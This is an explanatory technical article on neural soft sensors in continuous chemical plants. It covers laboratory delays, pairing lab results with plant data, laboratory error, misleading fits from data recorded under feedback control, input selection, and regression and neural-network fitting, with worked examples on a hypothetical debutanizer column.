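# Neural soft sensors in industrial process control: estimating delayed laboratory measurements, and how far the estimates can be trusted

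## Why plants estimate what the laboratory measures late

A soft sensor is a computer program that uses continuous readings, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, to estimate a quantity a factory cannot measure continuously, such as the percentage of an impurity in a product. The name combines "software" and "sensor" (Kadlec, *On robust and adaptive soft sensors*, 2009). Engineers also call these programs inferential sensors or virtual analysers. In a neural soft sensor, the program is an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers fit to the plant's past records.

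Plants want these estimates because a chemical analysis of the product can take hours, and the plant goes on making more of it in the meantime. A temperature probe, by contrast, gives a new reading every few seconds. Plant measurements are the readings from the instruments, the quality variable is the property that matters to the customer, and the laboratory result is the value an analyst finds for that property in a physical sample.

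### How a continuous plant works

In a continuous plant, raw material enters and product leaves without interruption. A batch plant, as in much of the food industry, makes one lot, stops and starts again. A typical chemical plant has a reactor, where the reactions take place, followed by distillation columns, which separate the product from everything else. A distillation column is a tall vessel with a heater at the bottom. Vapour rises through a stack of trays, the components that boil easily collect at the top, and the heavier ones leave at the bottom. Part of the condensed top product flows back down the column as reflux, which sharpens the separation. After start-up, operators try to keep the plant in a roughly constant state.

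Temperature, pressure, level and flow are easy to monitor. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) reports that plants usually measure them every few seconds, because the instruments are mature and fairly cheap. Instruments that measure composition or viscosity in the pipe exist but cost more, and plants still commonly draw a sample and analyse it elsewhere.

The control system uses the fast readings. For each important quantity, a controller compares the reading with a target, the setpoint, and moves a valve or changes the heating to close the gap. Skeirik's *Neural network process measurement and control*, a patent that the chemical company DuPont applied for in 1990, gives the example of baking a cake. The oven's thermostat holds the temperature at its setting, but the baker has to test the cake with a toothpick to see whether it is done, and perhaps change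 the setting. Similarly, a plant's controllers hold temperatures and flows steady by themselves, but somebody has to choose the setpoints, and choosing them well takes knowledge of the product.

That person is usually an operator in a control room, who watches the readings on screens and can change the setpoints. According to Kadlec, operators judge the state of the process largely from single variables and use experience to connect them. A data archive stores the readings with their times. For a laboratory measurement, a worker draws a sample from the process, an analyst tests it, and the result reaches the operator some time later, when the material it describes has already left the unit.

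### What the delay costs

The interval between samples and the time each analysis takes both make the operator's knowledge out of date. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, a survey by Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), reports that quality variables are usually sampled once per eight-hour shift or once a day. Some plants sample as often as every half hour.

The best-known example in the research literature is a debutanizer, a refinery column that removes butane from heavier hydrocarbons. Its operators want as little butane as possible in the bottom product. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) lists seven plant measurements available for estimating the butane content: the pressure and temperature at the top, the reflux and distillate flows, the temperature of one tray, and two temperatures at the bottom. New readings arrive about every 6 minutes, but the butane figure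 comes about 45 minutes late. This delay comes from transport rather than laboratory analysis. According to *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* (2024), the gas chromatograph that measures the butane sits on another column further downstream, so the material has to travel there first.

Most delays are longer. Urhan and Alakent (2019), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames*, collected records from five real plants, including the debutanizer. *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (2025) gives the interval for polypropylene. The dataset library OpenML (2022) hosts seven months of records from an iron-ore flotation plant, where air bubbles separate the valuable mineral from silica.

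| Quality variable | When a value arrives | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Butane in the bottom product of a debutanizer | About 45 minutes late | Urhan and Alakent |
| Silica in iron-ore concentrate | Every hour | OpenML |
| Melt flow rate of polypropylene (how easily the molten plastic flows) | Every 2 to 8 hours | *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* |
| Gasoline, diesel and liquefied gas from a catalytic cracker | After 8 hours to a day | Urhan and Alakent |
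| Melt index of polyethylene (a similar flow test) | Once a day | Urhan and Alakent |
| Fluorine in treated water | Every 24 hours | Urhan and Alakent |

At the flotation plant, some instruments give a reading every 20 seconds, so there are 180 readings for each silica value. Slow sampling also leaves little data for training a model. The catalytic cracker's record contains 104 observations, and the polyethylene plant's contains 331.

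While operators wait for a laboratory result, they act on old information or do not act. *Soft Sensor*, a Brazilian conference paper, describes an iron-ore plant where the silica result took at least two hours, so operators struggled to settle the plant after each change in the ore. Polymer plants have the same trouble when they switch between grades of plastic, because everything they make during the switch may be off-specification (outside the agreed limits). Chemical Processing's *Soft sensors win hard jobs* (2006) reports that Politeno, a Brazilian polyethylene maker with 60 grades, cut off-specification production during these transitions by 40% after it installed neural soft sensors. That gave it 4,000 to 5,000 tonnes more saleable product a year. The figures come from the plant's technical manager, and they do not separate the effect of the estimates from that of automatic control,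 because one of the plant's three lines also used the estimates to control the process automatically.

### A column with a 2.0% limit

In a hypothetical column, the product leaves the bottom at 80 tonnes an hour and may contain at most 2.0% butane. Workers draw a sample every 8 hours, at 06:00, 14:00 and 22:00, and the laboratory reports each result 2 hours later. The wait between samples and the wait for results add up, so the newest value the operator has is always between 2 and 10 hours old. The 06:00 value, for example, arrives at 08:00, and the next value arrives at 16:00.

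Suppose the 06:00 sample contains 1.8% butane, and a change in the feed then pushes the product over the limit at 07:30. The 14:00 sample is the first to show the change, and the operator gets the result at 16:00. By then the column has made off-specification product for 8½ hours, a total of 680 tonnes. If the change had come at 13:30, the total would have been 200 tonnes. The operator can reduce the risk by aiming for a lower butane content, say 1.6%, but removing the extra butane takes more heat, even on days when the feed doesn't change.

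A soft sensor that gave an estimate every minute would produce 480 estimates between one laboratory sample and the next. If these were accurate, the operator could respond within minutes of 07:30. Inaccurate estimates might lead the operator to waste heat on good product or let bad product through, and no laboratory result could show the error before 16:00.

### Physics, data and mixtures

Lawrence and colleagues sort soft sensors into three kinds, according to where the relation between the plant measurements and the quality variable comes from.

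A knowledge-driven soft sensor uses physical and chemical laws. For the hypothetical column the simplest law is that, in a steady state, all the butane that goes in must come out:

$$F z = D y + B x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{F z - D y}{B}$$

Here *F*, *D* and *B* are the flows of the feed, the top product and the bottom product, and *z*, *y* and *x* are the butane fractions in each. Take a feed of 100 tonnes an hour with 20% butane, and a top product of 20 tonnes an hour with 93% butane. The bottom product then contains (20 − 18.6) / 80, or 1.75%. But if the top product really contains 92% butane, the answer is 2.0%, exactly at the limit, so an error of one percentage point in *y* uses up the whole margin. The values of *z* and *y* may also come from the laboratory, in which case the calculation has to wait for them. This problem is still current. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day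 1* (2026) reports on an industry panel about the proper role of AI and advanced control when plants need laboratory analyses to work out their mass balances.

More detailed physical models also include heat, pressure and reaction rates. Kadlec notes that engineers develop these models mostly to plan and design plants, so the models tend to describe ideal conditions, which limits their use in real plants. Some quality variables have no usable physical model. The Australian refiner Worsley Alumina told Chemical Processing that it had built all its earlier soft sensors from physical principles but could not do so for the moisture in its product, which its laboratory measured only twice a day.

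Worsley turned to a data-driven soft sensor. Engineers collect past laboratory results and the corresponding plant measurements, choose a type of formula, and adjust its constants until the estimates come close to the results. The formula may be a weighted sum of temperatures and flows, or a neural network, which can also represent curved relations and combinations of variables. This approach requires much less knowledge of the process, but Lawrence and colleagues point out that it usually needs more data and that the fit may not hold far outside the conditions in those data. Even within those conditions, the fit can become less accurate as catalysts age and raw materials change.

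The third kind, the hybrid, combines the two. In a parallel hybrid, the physical model gives a first estimate and a fitted model corrects it. If the balance above has come out 0.1 points too high under similar conditions in the past, the correction brings 1.75% down to 1.65%. In a serial hybrid, the fitted model usually supplies a quantity that the physical equations need but nobody can derive, such as a reaction rate. Hybrids can extend the range of conditions a model can handle, but when conditions differ drastically from the training data, a parallel hybrid may be no more accurate than the physical model alone. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) instead proposes running a simulator of the plant, using a trial-and-error learning method to estimate the plant's internal state, and reading the missing quantities from the simulation.

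The great majority of research has been on data-driven models. Lawrence and colleagues counted publications from 2015 to 2023 and found that neural networks of all types made up 48% of the data-driven methods, and that hybrid models received the least attention of the three kinds.

### Two measures of accuracy

Two numbers appear in almost every report on a soft sensor. The root mean square error, or RMSE, is a typical size of the error, in the units of the quality variable. To find it, one takes the difference between each laboratory result and its estimate, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root:

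$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_N^2}{N}}, \qquad e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$$

*N* is the number of laboratory results, *y*ᵢ is one of them, *ŷ*ᵢ is its estimate and *e*ᵢ is the difference between the two. Squaring the errors makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

R-squared compares the errors with the natural variation of the quality variable:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

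where *ȳ* is the average of the laboratory results. A value of 1 means perfect estimates. At 0 the soft sensor does no better than a constant guess at that average, and below 0 it does worse.

Suppose four samples from the column contain 1.6, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.7% butane, and the estimates are 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7%. The RMSE is 0.11 percentage points and R-squared is 0.64. An engineer couldn't tell from either number that the largest error was on the third sample, the only one over the limit, or that its estimate was under the limit.

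R-squared also depends on how much the laboratory results varied during the test. If the results had been 1.2, 1.8, 2.7 and 1.5%, with the same four errors, the RMSE would still be 0.11, but R-squared would rise to 0.96. The RMSE depends on the units and spread of the variable, so Urhan and Alakent avoid using it to compare datasets. Some engineers instead report the correlation between estimates and results, which can be perfect even when every estimate is 0.3 percentage points too low.

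### From the first neural estimators to current use

Neural soft sensors date from the early 1990s. Skeirik's patent already describes most of a working system. An archive stores timestamped plant measurements and laboratory values, the system matches them by time, and the network trains on the differences between its estimates and the laboratory values. Once the error is small enough, the controller receives the network's output "in place of the actual measurement". The patent also provides for retraining the network as new laboratory values arrive, and for disconnecting the controller from the estimates. *Soft-sensing via artificial neural networks* (Willis, 1992) presented a neural estimator for process outputs with long measurement delays, drawing on industrial applications and simulations.

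DuPont's patent later passed to Pavilion Technologies, the company that supplied Politeno. In 2006 a Pavilion product manager told Chemical Processing that 80% of its customers' use was in closed loop, with a controller acting on the estimate automatically, up from 20% ten years earlier. This is one supplier's account of its own customers, but it shows that neural estimates were no longer used only to advise operators.

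Lawrence and colleagues name refineries and the steel, polymer and cement industries as the main users of soft sensors. In refining, the debutanizer is still a standard test case. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) uses it, estimating butane because gas chromatography is slow. Polymer researchers are still working on estimating melt flow. In minerals, *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes Metso's commercial product FrothSense+, which films the froth in flotation cells and estimates its speed, colour, texture and bubble sizes with a model trained on laboratory-confirmed data. In bioprocessing, one hybrid model of a fermentation estimates glucose from how the broth absorbs light.

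Water treatment has the same gap between fast and slow measurements. WaterTechOnline's *The missing measurement layer in industrial water* (2026) notes that plants may measure flow, acidity and conductivity continuously but depend on laboratories for nutrients and the oxygen demand of the waste. An operator may therefore learn too late that the incoming load has changed or that valuable product is being lost in the wastewater.

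The number of neural soft sensors in use in plants is hard to establish. Of the 534 publications that Lawrence and colleagues sorted by type of evidence, 414 used industrial data but only 13 reported industrial use. Two of those 13 concerned neural networks, both of simple types, and none of the 87 publications on deep networks reported industrial use. The true number is certainly higher, because companies do not publish everything they install, as Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge.

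## Matching laboratory results to plant measurements

A neural network learns from a table in which each row pairs one laboratory result with the plant measurements that belong to it. Engineers have to build this table themselves, because the archive stores each instrument's readings and the laboratory results as separate series, each with its own times. According to *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), this preparation can take longer than building the model.

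Lim and colleagues, a group of refinery engineers and academics, describe five common pitfalls. Engineers retrieve data without finding out what they mean at the plant. They expect a large amount of data to make up for poor quality. They ignore whether a controller was acting when the data were recorded. They misalign fast and slow measurements. They pursue small improvements in error scores that bring the plant no benefit. However, a 2010 survey of Japanese industry found that soft-sensor users worried more about upkeep than about accuracy.

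### Reading the archive

The tag name that the archive gives a series can be misleading. The conference slides for *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2023) show a yield series that drops to zero whenever the feed falls below a threshold, because a formula in the archive replaced the true, nonzero yield. Another tag looks like a flow meter reading but is calculated from two other meters.

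Many archives also compress their data. Control Global's *When real time data that isn't real* explains that the archive stores a new value only when the reading has moved by more than a set amount, such as 1%, and otherwise records a flat line. If that means 1% of an instrument range of 150 °C, a temperature can drift by up to 1.5 °C without the change being recorded. *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah, 2004) examines how this affects work that relies on archived data, including developing soft sensors. Storage is now cheap and many plants have switched compression off, but Lim and colleagues warn that the older years of a long record may still be compressed. The same temperature then appears to vary less in the older data than in the newer data, even if the process behaved the same way throughout.

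Engineers also have to remove the periods when the plant was not running. A low feed flow reading is not enough to identify them, because the flow meter may be faulty. In a record that Lim and colleagues show, the feed reading fell below 100 barrels a day in more than one period. The feed valve was closed during one of these periods, so the plant was down, but it was wide open during another, which means that the plant was running and the meter was faulty. Deleting every row with a feed reading below a threshold would have removed both periods. It can also remove real upsets, which the model may need to learn from. Statistical tests for outliers can also reject valid data, because a plant may have several normal ways of running.

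### A sample drawn at 14:00

The hypothetical column again has samples at 06:00, 14:00 and 22:00, with results two hours later. The temperature of one tray indicates how much butane the bottom product will contain: 1.8% at 95 °C, plus 0.1 percentage points for each degree below that. The liquid takes 20 minutes to travel from the tray to the sampling point. The tray stays at 95.0 °C all morning, then cools by 1.5 °C an hour from 12:00.

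The worker who draws the 14:00 sample collects liquid that left the tray at 13:40, when the temperature was 92.5 °C. The laboratory finds 2.05% butane and reports it at 16:00. By then the tray has cooled to 89.0 °C. An engineer could pair the result with any of three temperatures:

| Time of the temperature reading | Tray temperature | Butane this temperature leads to | Laboratory result | Error in the row |
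|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:40 (sample time minus travel time) | 92.5 °C | 2.05% | 2.05% | 0 |
| 14:00 (sample time) | 92.0 °C | 2.10% | 2.05% | 0.05 points |
| 16:00 (result time) | 89.0 °C | 2.40% | 2.05% | 0.35 points |

The error is the effect of temperature on the butane content, multiplied by the rate at which the temperature is changing and by the gap between the right time and the chosen one. Using the result time gives an error of 0.1 × 1.5 × 2⅓, or 0.35 percentage points, which is more than the 0.2-point margin between 1.8% and the 2.0% limit.

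The wrong pairing also changes the relation the model learns. A line through the 06:00 sample (95.0 °C, 1.8%) and the correctly paired 14:00 sample has the right slope, 0.1 points per degree. If the 14:00 sample is paired with the 16:00 temperature instead, the slope is only 0.04, and the soft sensor would respond less than half as strongly as it should the next time the tray cools. While the column is steady, all three pairings produce the same row. A badly aligned soft sensor can therefore look accurate through weeks of steady operation and fail when the operator needs it, at the first large change.

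To pair results correctly, the plant has to record when each sample was drawn. Lim and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the operator flips a switch in the control system when taking a sample, and the switch resets when the result arrives, so the archive has both times. A second switch lets the operator accept or reject the result, and engineers should leave rejected results out of the table. The plant later needs the same two times for the bias update, which shifts the running estimate according to its latest error.

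The recorded time can still be wrong. The operator may flip the switch too early or too late. In the example, flipping it 30 minutes late would add an error of 0.075 points. If the sampling point is at the end of a long pipe with a slow flow, the liquid in the bottle may have left the process well before the recorded time. Clocks on equipment from different vendors may also disagree.

### Estimating the travel time

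The simplest estimate of the 20 minutes is the residence time, the amount of material between two points divided by its flow. If 27 tonnes of liquid lie between the tray and the sampling point, and 80 tonnes flow through each hour, the liquid takes about 20 minutes. At 60 tonnes an hour it takes 27 minutes, so a fixed shift is right at only one production rate. In a well-stirred tank the calculation gives only an average, because some material leaves almost at once and some stays much longer.

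Plants with a model-based controller already have an estimate of how long each change takes to work through the process. At other plants, engineers can run a step test, in which they change one setting and time the response.

Cross-correlation estimates the delay from the records alone. The engineer shifts an upstream series *x* against a downstream series *y* by *k* steps, calculates the correlation, and repeats this for every plausible shift:

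$$r(k)=\frac{\sum_t (x_{t-k}-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_{t-k}-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The estimated delay is the shift with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. The method needs a record in which the process varied, and it gives a single delay for the whole record. It is harder to apply between an instrument and the laboratory than between two instruments, because three laboratory results a day give only about 90 points a month.

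A neural network can learn to estimate a delay that varies. *Delay-Guided Attention for Quality Prediction in Multistage Manufacturing* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a method. It uses 22,854 records from a liquid-sugar plant, taken every 15 minutes, with 24 measurements from the feed and three processing stages. For each pair of neighbouring stages, the network condenses the last three hours of readings. It compares the current downstream state with the upstream states 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 minutes earlier, gives each of the six delays a score, and turns the scores into probabilities. A second network makes the forecast, giving more weight to upstream readings at the more likely delays. This kind of weighting is called attention.

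Nobody had recorded the true delays at the plant, so the researchers shifted the data by known amounts in half of the suitable stretches and trained the delay estimator on these. In tests with known delays, its estimates were within one time step of the true delay at 90% of the points. It gave fewer false alarms than moving-window cross-correlation on both the shifted plant data and a simulated series, but on the simulated series the two methods were about equally accurate in estimating the size of the delays.

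To test the forecasts, Zhang and colleagues trained their model on the earlier 80% of the plant's records and tested it on the rest. Its RMSE was 5.24, averaged over three runs. The best comparison model, a network that models the order of the stages without explicitly estimating delays, had an RMSE of 5.75, and linear regression had 8.86.

These results provide little evidence about laboratory values. The forecast is for a product flow recorded every 15 minutes, and it reaches only 15 minutes ahead. The comparison lacks a persistence baseline, which predicts that the next value will equal the last known one and can be hard to beat over so short a time. The training data also treat the unshifted records as having no delay, although the sugar took time to travel in those records too. The estimator therefore learned to find shifts that the researchers had added to an unknown travel time.

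### Filling the gaps between results

Plant measurements arrive every minute and laboratory results every eight hours, so almost every row in a minute-by-minute table lacks a laboratory value. Archive software often fills the gaps. Lim and colleagues note that, by default, an export repeats each laboratory value until the next one arrives, which is called forward filling. Some engineers fill backwards instead, copying each result to the minutes before it, and others draw a straight line between results.

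All three methods fill in values for times when no sample was taken, and those values can be wrong. In the example, forward filling puts 2.05% in the table at 16:00, when the product at the sampling point contained 2.35%. Backward filling puts 2.05% at 10:00, when the product contained 1.8%. A straight line from 06:00 to 14:00 gives 1.99% at noon, when the butane content was still 1.8%.

In *Unlocking Optimal Flotation Outcomes*, AlMuhaisen, AlHarbi and colleagues (2025) modelled phosphate grade in a flotation plant that had readings every minute and laboratory results every two to four hours. On the advice of specialists, they assumed that each result described the period before it, so they filled the gaps backwards. A result received at 15:00 became the value for every minute since the previous result. They then compared the mean, median, variance and standard deviation before and after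 filling. These statistics do not depend on the order of the values, so they cannot reveal a timing error.

Backward filling makes more sense when the laboratory analyses a composite sample, which combines material collected throughout the period. The result is then an average, so it belongs in a single row with the average of the plant measurements over the same period. Copying it into 240 rows makes the dataset look larger without adding information about the product, and randomly splitting those rows into training and test sets puts copies of the same result in both.

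Keeping one row for each laboratory result is safer. For the column, that means three rows a day, or about 1,100 a year. Each row holds the plant measurements from the correct earlier time, or a short history leading up to it. The minutes between results have no laboratory value.

### The laboratory's own error

Even a correctly paired result differs from the true value. Lim and colleagues give the example of motor octane number, a measure of how well a fuel resists knocking in an engine. The standard test has a reproducibility of 0.9, so two laboratories can differ by that much on the same fuel without either making a mistake. They conclude that, for a typical octane number of 90, a soft sensor judged against results from different laboratories cannot have an error below 1%.

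That limit is too strict if it refers to the RMSE. In such test standards, reproducibility is the difference that two laboratories exceed in only one case in 20. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 / 2.8, or 0.32, in a single result. If the errors of the laboratory and the soft sensor are independent, their squares add up:

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{measured}}^2 \approx \text{RMSE}_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{lab}}^2$$

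Here *σ*ₗₐᵦ is the standard deviation of the laboratory error. A perfect soft sensor would have a measured RMSE of about 0.32, and one with a true RMSE of 0.30 would have a measured RMSE of 0.44. If a test with many samples gives an RMSE well below 0.32, the test is probably flawed.

Random laboratory errors partly cancel when a model learns from many results, so a soft sensor can be more accurate than any single analysis, although comparing it with single analyses cannot show this. Constant errors do not cancel, and Lim and colleagues mention laboratory instruments that drift slowly until someone recalibrates them. A network trained on results from such an instrument learns the same offset, and it still scores well as long as the test results share that offset.

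### Why records made under control mislead

A model can learn the wrong relation even from a table with the right times and accurate laboratory results, because operators and controllers react to the quality variable. Lim and colleagues retell an example that MacGregor, Marlin and Kresta published in 1991. In a distillation column, more reflux makes the top product purer, but an engineer who fitted a regression to the column's records found that purity was lower when reflux was higher. The operator had been raising the reflux whenever a disturbance lowered the purity, and reducing it when the purity was high.

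Two equations reproduce the effect. Let *p* be the change in purity from its usual value, *R* the change in reflux, and *d* the change in purity that a disturbance would cause by itself:

$$p = aR + d, \qquad R = -kp$$

The constant *a* is the true effect of reflux on purity, and *k* is the strength of the operator's reaction. The second equation gives *p* = −*R*/*k*, so all the records lie on a line with a slope of −1/*k*, whatever the value of *a*.

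Suppose an extra tonne of reflux an hour adds 0.1 points of purity, and the operator adds 10 tonnes an hour for every point lost. A disturbance that would have lowered purity by 1 point then leaves reflux 5 tonnes an hour higher and purity 0.5 points lower. Regressing purity on reflux gives a slope of −0.1 points per tonne, although the true effect is +0.1. In practice operators also change the reflux for other reasons, so the fitted slope falls between these two values.

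A soft sensor that has learned the wrong sign can still give correct estimates as long as the operator keeps reacting in the same way, because high reflux then indicates low purity. The estimates fail when the reaction changes, for example because someone retunes the controller or switches it off. Using them for automatic control is also dangerous, because the controller would reduce the reflux when trying to raise the purity.

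Engineers can check the archive to see whether each controller was in automatic or manual mode, but the mode can mislead too. In a record that Lim and colleagues show, a temperature controller switched to manual after 17:00, but the process was still under automatic control because a higher-level controller had taken over the flow that the temperature controller normally adjusted.

A more reliable remedy is to move the reflux on purpose. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, show that ordinary regression on records made under feedback can get the sign of an effect wrong, and that an independent test signal recovers the right effect. In the example, engineers would add 2 tonnes an hour of reflux at times chosen without regard to the purity, and the operator would react by cutting 1 tonne an hour. On average the reflux would rise by 1 tonne an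 hour and the purity by 0.1 points, so the true effect is 0.1 points per tonne an hour. The disturbances average out over many such moves. The drawback is that the tests disturb the product, so Lim and colleagues advise writing a detailed test plan first.

### Choosing the inputs

Engineers also have to decide which measurements to include, because using all of them can make the model worse. Lim and colleagues describe a soft sensor that estimates the bio-based content of a refinery's fuel. Its performance was mediocre with all the available measurements and much better after the developers chose the inputs using process knowledge and causal analysis.

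*Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling*, from January 2026, automates this choice. If the reflux influences the butane content, the recent history of the butane content should contain information about the reflux. The method finds past moments when the butane content behaved as it does now and uses the reflux at those moments to reconstruct the present reflux. The correlation between the reconstructed and real values is the causal strength. The method repeats the calculation for delays of up to 100 time steps, so it selects delays as well as measurements. A second version discounts any influence that reaches the butane content only through another measurement.

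The study tested the method on the debutanizer and on a stirred reactor, always training on earlier data and testing on later data. A linear model made the estimates. The table gives the average RMSE, with each quality variable scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| How the inputs were chosen | Debutanizer | Stirred reactor |
|---|---|---|
| All measurements at all delays | 0.122 | 0.141 |
| Correlation | 0.106 | 0.095 |
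| Causal strength | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| Causal strength, direct influence only | 0.103 | 0.079 |

In one debutanizer run, selecting inputs by causal strength reduced the candidates from 700 (seven measurements at 100 delays each) to 105. Counting only direct influence gave a slightly higher average error but steadier results. Across different divisions of the training data, the worst RMSE on the debutanizer was 0.103 with this version and 0.110 with the first. The best of three neural networks tested on the debutanizer averaged 0.147. The study attributes the networks' poor results to the small amount of training data.

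The method correctly identifies reflux as a strong cause of the butane content, but it does not solve the reflux problem, because an ordinary regression then sets the weight of the reflux from the same records. If those records come from a column under control, the weight can still have the wrong sign. The study mentions control loops only as a source of delay, and its accuracy tests would not necessarily reveal a wrong sign, because the estimates can remain accurate while the control stays the same.

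Process control can also hide a cause altogether. The method detected little influence from the debutanizer's pressure or the reactor's feed flow, although both should matter in theory. According to the study, this is because the plants held them almost constant.

*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) tested eight other methods on 1,190 simulated batch plants, where the true causes are known. Adding a controller made little difference to three methods that account for the other measurements when assessing each one. When the simulation combined several difficulties, such as a weak signal and hidden common causes, the best method ranked a true cause first in only 48% of the plants, and plain correlation did so in 16%. The benchmark never includes the valve that the controller moves as a candidate input, so it doesn't cover the reflux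 case either.

Ziletti counts a measurement as a wrong answer if it responds to the quality variable without influencing it. This criterion suits an engineer looking for something to adjust, but a soft sensor can still use such measurements. For example, a temperature that responds to the butane content carries information about it. Engineers can test how the finished model responds to inputs that people or controllers adjust. They can raise the reflux in the model, for instance, while holding the other inputs fixed, and check that the estimate moves in the direction expected from the physics.

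## How the neural network produces an estimate

The hypothetical column's training table has about 1,100 rows for each year of data. A model is a formula that turns the plant measurements in a row into an estimate of the laboratory result. The simplest useful formula is a weighted sum, and a neural network is built from many weighted sums.

### Linear regression and partial least squares

Linear regression multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the products:

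$$\hat{y} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p$$

The *x* values are the measurements, the *w* values are their weights and *b* is a constant. Fitting means choosing the weights and constant that minimize the sum of the squared errors over the training table. With one tray temperature *T*, the formula for the column is *ŷ* = 11.3 − 0.1*T*, which gives 1.8% butane at 95 °C and 2.0% at 93 °C.

When two measurements move together, which statisticians call collinearity, the training data may not determine their separate weights. Suppose the table also contains the temperature of a neighbouring tray, and the two temperatures were always equal in the training data. Weights of −0.05 and −0.05 then fit as well as +0.9 and −1.0, because both pairs add up to −0.1. If the second thermometer later reads 0.5 °C too high, the first pair lowers the estimate by 0.025 percentage points, while the second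 lowers it by 0.5 points, which could make product at 2.4% look safe.

Partial least squares, or PLS, avoids this by first combining the measurements into a few weighted sums, called latent variables, and then running the regression on those. Urhan and Alakent give the rule for choosing the weights *c* of each sum *t*:

$$\max_{c}\ \operatorname{corr}(y,t)^2\,\operatorname{var}(t), \qquad t = c_1x_1+\dots+c_px_p,\quad c_1^2+\dots+c_p^2=1$$

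Partial least squares (PLS) builds weighted sums of the inputs that vary a lot and also follow the quality variable. The average of the two tray temperatures does both, but their difference hardly varies, so PLS gives the two thermometers equal weight. Each further sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Engineers choose the number of sums by testing the model on rows left out of the fitting.

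Another cure is to penalise large weights:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|w_j|^q$$

The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With *q* = 2 the method is ridge regression, which would give the two thermometers weights of −0.05 each. With *q* = 1 it is the lasso, which tends to keep one of two similar measurements and give the other a weight of zero.

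Even these simple models are less accurate when training data are scarce. Urhan and Alakent trained PLS and lasso models on debutanizer measurements from many past times. With 250 training observations, the RMSE was 0.156 for PLS and 0.103 for the lasso. With a larger training set, the errors fell to 0.093 and 0.084.

### A network with two inputs

In a linear formula, a degree of cooling has the same effect at every temperature. A feedforward neural network can represent a curve instead, because it has a layer of intermediate quantities, the hidden units, between the measurements and the estimate. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the measurements and passes it through an S-shaped function. Bonavita and Matsko, in *Neural Network Technology Applied to Refinery Inferential Analyzer Problems*, use the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

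$$\hat{y} = c+\sum_{k=1}^{H} v_k\,\sigma\!\left(a_k+\sum_{j=1}^{p}w_{kj}x_j\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*H* is the number of hidden units, *a*ₖ is the constant of unit *k*, and *v*ₖ is its weight in the estimate. Without the S-shaped function, the formula would reduce to linear regression.

A small network for the column might use the tray temperature and the pressure. The pressure matters because liquids boil at a higher temperature when the pressure rises, so the same temperature then means more butane. Engineers usually rescale the inputs to similar ranges. Here *x*₁ is the temperature minus 95 °C, divided by 2, and *x*₂ is the pressure minus its normal value, divided by 0.2 bar. Suppose training has produced two hidden units with these weights, and *c* = 1.485:

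| Hidden unit | Constant | Weight of temperature | Weight of pressure | Weight in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 0.3 |

The tray is at 93 °C and the pressure is 0.1 bar above normal, so *x*₁ = −1 and *x*₂ = 0.5. The calculation, called a forward pass, takes three lines:

$$z_1 = 0+(-1)(-1)+(0.5)(0.5)=1.25, \qquad \sigma(z_1)=0.777$$

$$z_2 = -3+(-2)(-1)+(1)(0.5)=-0.5, \qquad \sigma(z_2)=0.378$$

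$$\hat{y}=1.485+0.6\times0.777+0.3\times0.378=2.06$$

The estimate is 2.06% butane, just over the limit. At normal pressure it would be 2.00%. Repeating the calculation at normal pressure for 97, 95, 93 and 91 °C gives 1.65, 1.80, 2.00 and 2.23%, so each 2 °C drop raises the estimate by more than the one before.

The same network shows why neural estimates can fail outside the range of their training data. Both sigmoids level off at 1, so the estimate can never exceed 1.485 + 0.6 + 0.3, or 2.385%, however cold the tray gets. A linear model's estimate would at least keep rising, though not necessarily at the right rate.

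### Fitting the weights

Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little to reduce a quantity called the loss. Cao, Su and colleagues, in *A Novel Automated Soft Sensor Design Tool for Industrial Applications*, give a common form, the average squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2+\lambda\sum w^2, \qquad w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

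The second formula is gradient descent. The derivative gives the direction in which the loss rises, so each weight moves a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step.

Suppose the laboratory finds 0.10 points more butane than the network estimated in the example. Ignoring the penalty, the derivative for the first unit's output weight is −2 × 0.10 × 0.777, or −0.155. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.600 to 0.616, and the next estimate for similar conditions will be slightly higher. The computer calculates the derivatives for the weights inside the hidden units using the chain rule of calculus, a procedure known as backpropagation. It repeats these steps over the whole table, often thousands of times.

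The error on the training rows usually keeps falling, but the error on other rows eventually starts to rise. By then the network is fitting laboratory errors and coincidences, which is called overfitting. One defence is early stopping, in which engineers set some rows aside and end the training when the error on those rows stops falling.

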